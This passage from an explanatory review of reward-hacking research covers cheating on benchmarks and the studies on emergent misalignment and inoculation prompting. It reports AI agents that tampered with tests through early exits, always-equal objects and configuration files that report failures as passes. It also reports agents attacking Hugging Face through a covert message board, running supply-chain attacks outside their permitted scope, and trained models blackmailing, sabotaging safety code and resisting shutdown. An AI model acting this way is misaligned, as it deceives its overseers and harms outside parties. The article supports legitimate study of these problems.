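| Discard | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, honestly solving three and failing three, and cheats successfully on the other four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating runs are discarded and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Depending on the rule, tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it. METR also lost its results for several of the longest tasks by discarding runs. It does not consider any of its three estimates robust.

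Ludwig and colleagues' results show how misleading the usual rule can be. With a network connection and no instruction about sources, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 89.6 per cent of tasks, but 72.1 percentage points of that came from runs in which a shortcut had succeeded. Counting those runs as failures leaves 17.5 per cent. When instructed to work independently, the same model solved 76.9 per cent, or 71.2 per cent with successful shortcuts counted as failures. It could evidently have solved most of the tasks honestly, but without the instruction it looked up the answers. A cheating run is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have done the work itself.

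Which rule to use depends on what the number is for. Someone choosing a programming agent wants to know how well it does on tasks without a leaked answer. Someone estimating what an agent could do on a poorly secured network has reason to count exploits, at least those that rely on faults other networks share. Counting successes that relied on a solution left in the test by mistake would overstate both abilities.

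Even detecting the cheating involves judgement. Fu and colleagues had four language models review the transcripts of the finished benchmark. On the 2,272 runs that all four scored, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15 per cent as at least suspicious, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 20.2 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 28.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 68.3 per cent. These figures include minor acts such as probing for solution files. The models flagged between zero and 3.2 per cent of runs as outright exploits. Fu and colleagues say the comparison does not show which judge is most accurate.

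Opportunities to hack rewards also affect how often models do it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that reward hacking generally rose with successive model releases across five groups of benchmarks, until the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But the paper did not standardize access to project histories and networks across tests, and some tasks offered more opportunities than others. It therefore treats the increase as a description of what happened in those tests, not as a measure of the models' own tendencies.

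### Attacks on outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

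If METR is right about the aim, this was task gaming that used real vulnerabilities against a company with no part in the task. The distinction between the scorer and the answers matters for prevention, because removing every answer from the agents' reach, as *Coding or Cheating?* did in its container, would not have removed the apparent reason for the attack. The message board also gave the agents a means of acting that nobody had intended to provide. An assessment of one isolated agent would have missed what the agents could do together.

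The agents' aim is harder to establish than the intrusion itself, especially because there were many agents and they may not all have been doing the same thing for the same reason. The harm to Hugging Face is the same whatever the aim was, but a designer deciding what to change needs to know whether the agents were seeking a better score, carrying out the hacking task too broadly, or copying one another.

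In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported controlled tests that measured attacks outside the assigned task. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack compromises software or a supplier that other organisations rely on. In some runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its permitted scope without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so less often. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to try to block hacking by Astra.

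The comparison counts only completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may reflect more attempts, greater skill or both. Attempts and successes can differ widely, as they did when Ludwig and colleagues removed the network connection. An owner deciding whether to give such a model network access would want to know both rates. If the newer model mainly attempts more attacks, instructions or different training might help. If it attempts about as many but succeeds more often, a restriction that was enough for the older model may not be enough for the newer one.

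## Whether exploits learned in training spread to other behaviour

The warehouse robot's trick with the thin wall is useless in a building where the wall is solid. The trick might still be a warning if learning it changed what the robot does elsewhere, but a robot that only drives, lifts and scans has little other behaviour to change. A language model uses one network to write code, give medical advice and answer questions about its own goals, so training it to cheat at one task could also change how it handles the others.

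Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, provided early evidence that exploits learned in training can spread. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which it had never done in training. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. A model without the loophole training never did so in 100,000 trials. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* also reports that models trained to exploit one flaw in supervision sometimes exploited others.

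In both studies, cheating led to more cheating. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a broader effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of those models then gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved.

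### Harmless cheating in conversation

Insecure code can hurt people, so a model might plausibly associate it with other harmful behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked whether harmless cheating has the same effect. They wrote more than a thousand short conversations in which a user sets a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and explains how the answer will be scored. The assistant does the task badly but in a way that scores well. These are ordinary reward exploits, and most of the tasks involve no software that the assistant could tamper with.

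Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two sizes of Qwen3 to imitate example conversations that contained cheating, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The trained models cheated on new kinds of task and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scores. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Training on similar control conversations without the cheating did not produce this broader change. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) point out in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* that only some of the models that learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways.

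The control makes fine-tuning in general an unlikely explanation. But the models only copied cheating that the researchers had written. Reinforcement learning might have a different effect, because it strengthens behaviour that the model produced itself.

### Cheating on Anthropic's coding tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding tasks from the training that Anthropic gives its own Claude models, choosing tasks they knew to be vulnerable. Since a model might take a long time to discover the vulnerabilities, they told it about them, either in the prompt or by first training it on invented documents that described them. They concentrated on three hacks:

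- ending the program with a success code before any test has checked an answer;
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with;
- adding a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

The configuration file hack is reward tampering, and ending the program early comes close to it, because both interfere with the tests. The second hack, redefining a comparison, also appears in *ImpossibleBench*. None of the three hacks relies on a simulation error, since they would work on any computer that ran the tests the same way.

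After the model learned to hack, MacDiarmid and colleagues ran six evaluations of unrelated bad behaviour. In one, the model reads emails saying that a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In another, an AI trading assistant would gain influence if a human colleague were caught breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation. The hacking model behaved worse on such tests than comparison models that had not learned to hack. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about concealing its real aims. When given work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

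Preventing the hacks during training prevented the broader change. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective.

The study used real training tasks, which is a strength. However, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, object that Denison's and MacDiarmid's teams both used closed models and reported few training details. This makes it hard for other researchers to repeat the experiments or tell how far the results extend to other models.

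### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward in place and changes the model's training instructions. The developer adds a sentence or two saying that the exploit is acceptable, or otherwise describing the unwanted behaviour, and removes them after training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of attempts during training. A reduction of that size would take a model from misbehaving in 20 of 100 test scenarios to misbehaving in between two and five.

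In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting early or by returning the answers the tests checked for. Their misalignment score combined eight ratings from simulated conversations with the rates of blackmail and framing in scenarios like those above. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those that failed to learn showed no such increase. With an inoculating prompt, the models still learned to hack nearly all the time, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never hacked. Training on a version with the loopholes closed also kept misalignment low.

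The inoculated and ordinary models exploited the same fault in the tests in the same way and for the same reward, but training affected their other behaviour differently. How an exploit works therefore does not determine what else a model learns from it, and a classification based only on the fault would miss this difference.

An unforeseen valid strategy must, by definition, be acceptable to the designer, which explains part of the difference. If a prompt asks the model to get past the tests by any means, an early exit is acceptable for that task. Exiting early is therefore close to a valid strategy under that prompt but a reward exploit under another.

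But inoculation can work without giving the model permission. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the conversations from *School of Reward Hacks*, and the model again became misaligned. Misalignment fell substantially when they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, which permits nothing. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from training on insecure code and on answers expressing unpopular artistic tastes, such as a liking for recorder solos played out of tune. Mia Taylor worked on both studies, so this was not an independent replication of the original misalignment result.

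Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising to the model. In supervised training, if the model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the update to that word's internal score is proportional to $1-p$. If a prompt raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the update shrinks by the same factor. Smaller updates put less pressure on the model to behave that way everywhere.

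In their simplest experiment, for example, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. The prompt had accounted for the Spanish, so the model mainly learned the capitals.

The wording of the prompt therefore matters. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one without that detail did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculating prompts fail to bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. It also cites earlier work by Wichers and colleagues, who found that prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better.

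Inoculation may also leave a model capable of the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from inoculated models by later using a prompt about writing code, even though the prompt did not ask for misaligned answers. A model that behaves well under its usual prompt may therefore still misbehave under another.

### Permission written into documents

A developer might prefer to permit reward hacking once, before training, rather than in every prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this by generating about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. They trained the model on these documents, then on the vulnerable coding problems.

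The documents worked by ordinary tests, as the model spoke more favourably about reward hacking, defended this view when challenged and approved more often of its own hacked answers. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than it was without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with them and 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without. Some of this difference existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents had made it more likely to try to stop the monitoring system. When Jose and Stastny left out that test, the model with the documents was still more misaligned after learning to hack.

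The researchers suspect that the model already associated reward hacking with other bad behaviour from its pretraining text, and that the documents strengthened this association. In a comparison experiment, they used about 19,000 documents to associate hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Learning to hack then increased that preference, though neither the documents nor the hacking did so alone. The documents did not break the existing association between hacking and other bad behaviour.

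Jose and Stastny tried only one model and one set of coding problems, so more or better documents might have worked. Their result still shows that a developer cannot reliably predict what training will do to a model by asking it whether it approves of cheating.

### Models that cheated without becoming misaligned

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no emergent misalignment in two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, which they trained on many different coding tasks with exploitable tests. They used no documents or hints, so the models had to find the exploits for themselves, and both learned to cheat. On one set of tasks, whose tests the researchers had expected to be hard to evade, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a fake one that always reported success.

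The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including ones from *School of Reward Hacks* and *ImpossibleBench*, but not to the six evaluations used by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Scores on those stayed near zero, except on the monitoring test, which Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation. They warned the models strongly that cheating was unsafe and a sign of misalignment, but kept rewarding cheating. If forbidden cheating teaches a model to disregard its developers, this should have increased misalignment. The models cheated less at first but then resumed, and their behaviour on the wider tests did not change. This is evidence against the idea that prohibited exploits always spread to other behaviour. It doesn't show that permission is unnecessary, because there was no misalignment for permission to reduce.

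Both models did become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, so the training method may explain the difference. Eshuijs and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers keeps some of the protection that earlier safety training gave it, because it can only reinforce what the model already produces. Imitating somebody else's examples bypasses that protection. But this does not explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment after reinforcement learning.

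Yudelson and Ivanov guess that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general tendency to do wrong. The models often tried one exploit on a new task and gave up if it failed. In one maze, they could have found the file that computed the reward, but they rarely looked. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' claim that learning shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as a target separate from the task, and that cheating can then grow into deception. At most, these models learned to treat the evaluator as a separate target, and only on tasks similar to those in training.

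The UK AI Security Institute's replication falls in between. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, its models reliably learned to hack but became misaligned inconsistently, with overall misalignment rates of about 4 to 12 per cent in the worst cases. Jose and Stastny report that the institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. A benefit would have been hard to detect with so little misalignment and so much variation between runs.

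The environment can also change how a model's size affects exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on simulated conversations, half of them with users who gave good ratings to harmful advice that they wanted to hear. Larger models exploited these users less when given the role of a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when given the role of a general chatbot (0.81). The reward had the same flaw in both cases, because it measured users' satisfaction rather than their welfare. Further experiments traced much of the difference to the role in the prompt and to how clearly the prompt identified which users were easy to exploit.

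### Exploits that pass between agents

An exploit can also spread when one agent copies another, without any further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four open models on hard programming problems, using the same three hacks as MacDiarmid and colleagues. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of the three, passed the vulnerable tests and failed a stricter check.

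They described the hacks in the training prompt but varied what the prompt said about using them. All the models learned to hack under all five versions of the prompt, although the versions that prohibited hacking delayed it and reduced it slightly. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning behind each hack openly acknowledged it. The table gives the percentage of hacks that were openly acknowledged.

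| What the training prompt said | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Please hack; it helps us | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Just pass the grading script | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| No instruction either way | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Do not hack | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

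When hacking was permitted, it was easy to see in all four models' reasoning, but three of them were much less open about it when it was prohibited. The smaller Qwen model sometimes described its hacks in its reasoning as protection against hacking, though it could still identify the three methods as hacks when asked factual questions. A developer who prohibits an exploit but keeps rewarding it may therefore get a model that cheats almost as often and is harder to catch.

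For the copying experiments, Hu and colleagues used agents that had learned about the hacks from documents instead of from the prompt. They gave each agent's successful programs as examples to a second agent, which then had to solve a different problem. This table shows the percentage of the second agent's programs that were hacks after it saw ten examples.

| Second agent | Examples mainly altered the test report | Examples mainly exited early |
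|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Some of the strongest models copied hacks the most, partly because a model needs enough skill to make a copied hack work. The results for GPT-5.5 show that skill alone doesn't lead to copying. But when its first attempt failed and the tests returned an error message, GPT-5.5 hacked in up to a quarter of cases.

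The file that alters the test report spread more easily than the early exit. Hu and colleagues think it did so because it resembles ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse, whereas an exit command at the start of a program has no obvious purpose. Both interfere with the tests, so the difference in spread probably depends more on how the code looks than on the kind of exploit.

They also work out when a hack will spread along a chain of agents. Let $x$ be the small share of hacked programs among those one agent passes on. If the next agent sees $k$ of them, the chance that one is a hack is roughly $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it then writes a successful hack itself, and let $u_0$ be its chance of passing when it has seen no hacks. Its share of hacks is then about

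$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x .$$

The hack spreads if the fraction is above 1. With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of copying, the fraction is 1.25 for an agent that passes 40 per cent of the time without hacks. It is about 0.63 for an agent that passes 80 per cent of the time, because that agent produces enough programs that pass without hacks to keep the hack from spreading.

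The experimental results are broadly consistent. On the full set of problems, honest programs tended to reduce the share of hacks. On difficult problems, hacks persisted in several chains, and among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents early exits became more common at each step. The code comments also gave more persuasive reasons for exiting early.

Hu and colleagues tested only whether agents copied the hacks. They did not test whether the agents became worse at anything else, or whether an agent trained with permission passes on its hacks less often than one trained under a prohibition. Their results are a reason not to assess agents separately when they will share code. The agent delivered fewer hacks when it or a separate agent reviewed its work, but the reviewers also rejected some correct programs.

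### Staged cheating, small effects and artificial tests

Most of these experiments helped the models cheat. Taylor and colleagues wrote the cheating for them, and MacDiarmid and colleagues told them which hacks to look for. Jose and Stastny found that invented documents can also change a model before it has cheated. But they and MacDiarmid's team also saw the effect when they used only a prompt, which is the best evidence that it isn't just a product of the documents. Yudelson and Ivanov gave no hints and saw no effect, which is the best evidence that it is. However, they also used different models and tasks, so their result does not show that the missing hints were the reason.

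The effect may also be less common than published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce it failed and were never published. Nobody can check how many attempts there were or how well they were done.

Where exploits do spread to other behaviour, the effect can be small. Denison's model tampered with its reward in about 0.14 per cent of trials. At that rate, a model with a million similar opportunities would tamper about 1,400 times. The harm would depend on what each attempt could affect, and the rate could be very different outside the experiment.

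The evaluations are also artificial. Few real trading assistants receive a set of emails that makes it easy and profitable to frame a colleague, and another language model usually judges whether the answer was misaligned. Such scenarios may exaggerate the danger or miss some of it. Chat questions missed some when MacDiarmid's safety-trained model answered them well but still misbehaved as an agent.

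None of these studies compares the three categories directly. The coding experiments involve flawed rewards and tampering, and inoculation comes closest to including a valid strategy because it allows an action that would otherwise be an exploit. Nobody has tested whether exploiting a simulation error spreads in the same way. To find out, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same coding tasks for the same reward. One copy could pass by using a solution left in the project by mistake, another by altering the tests, and the third by taking an unexpected but legitimate shortcut. The researchers could then run the same tests of unrelated behaviour on all three.

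If Jose and Stastny are right about associations, whether an exploit spreads to other behaviour would depend on whether the model had learned to connect it with wrongdoing. Copying a leftover solution looks like cheating, even though it works only in the training project, so it might spread more than using a real vulnerability that looks like routine configuration.
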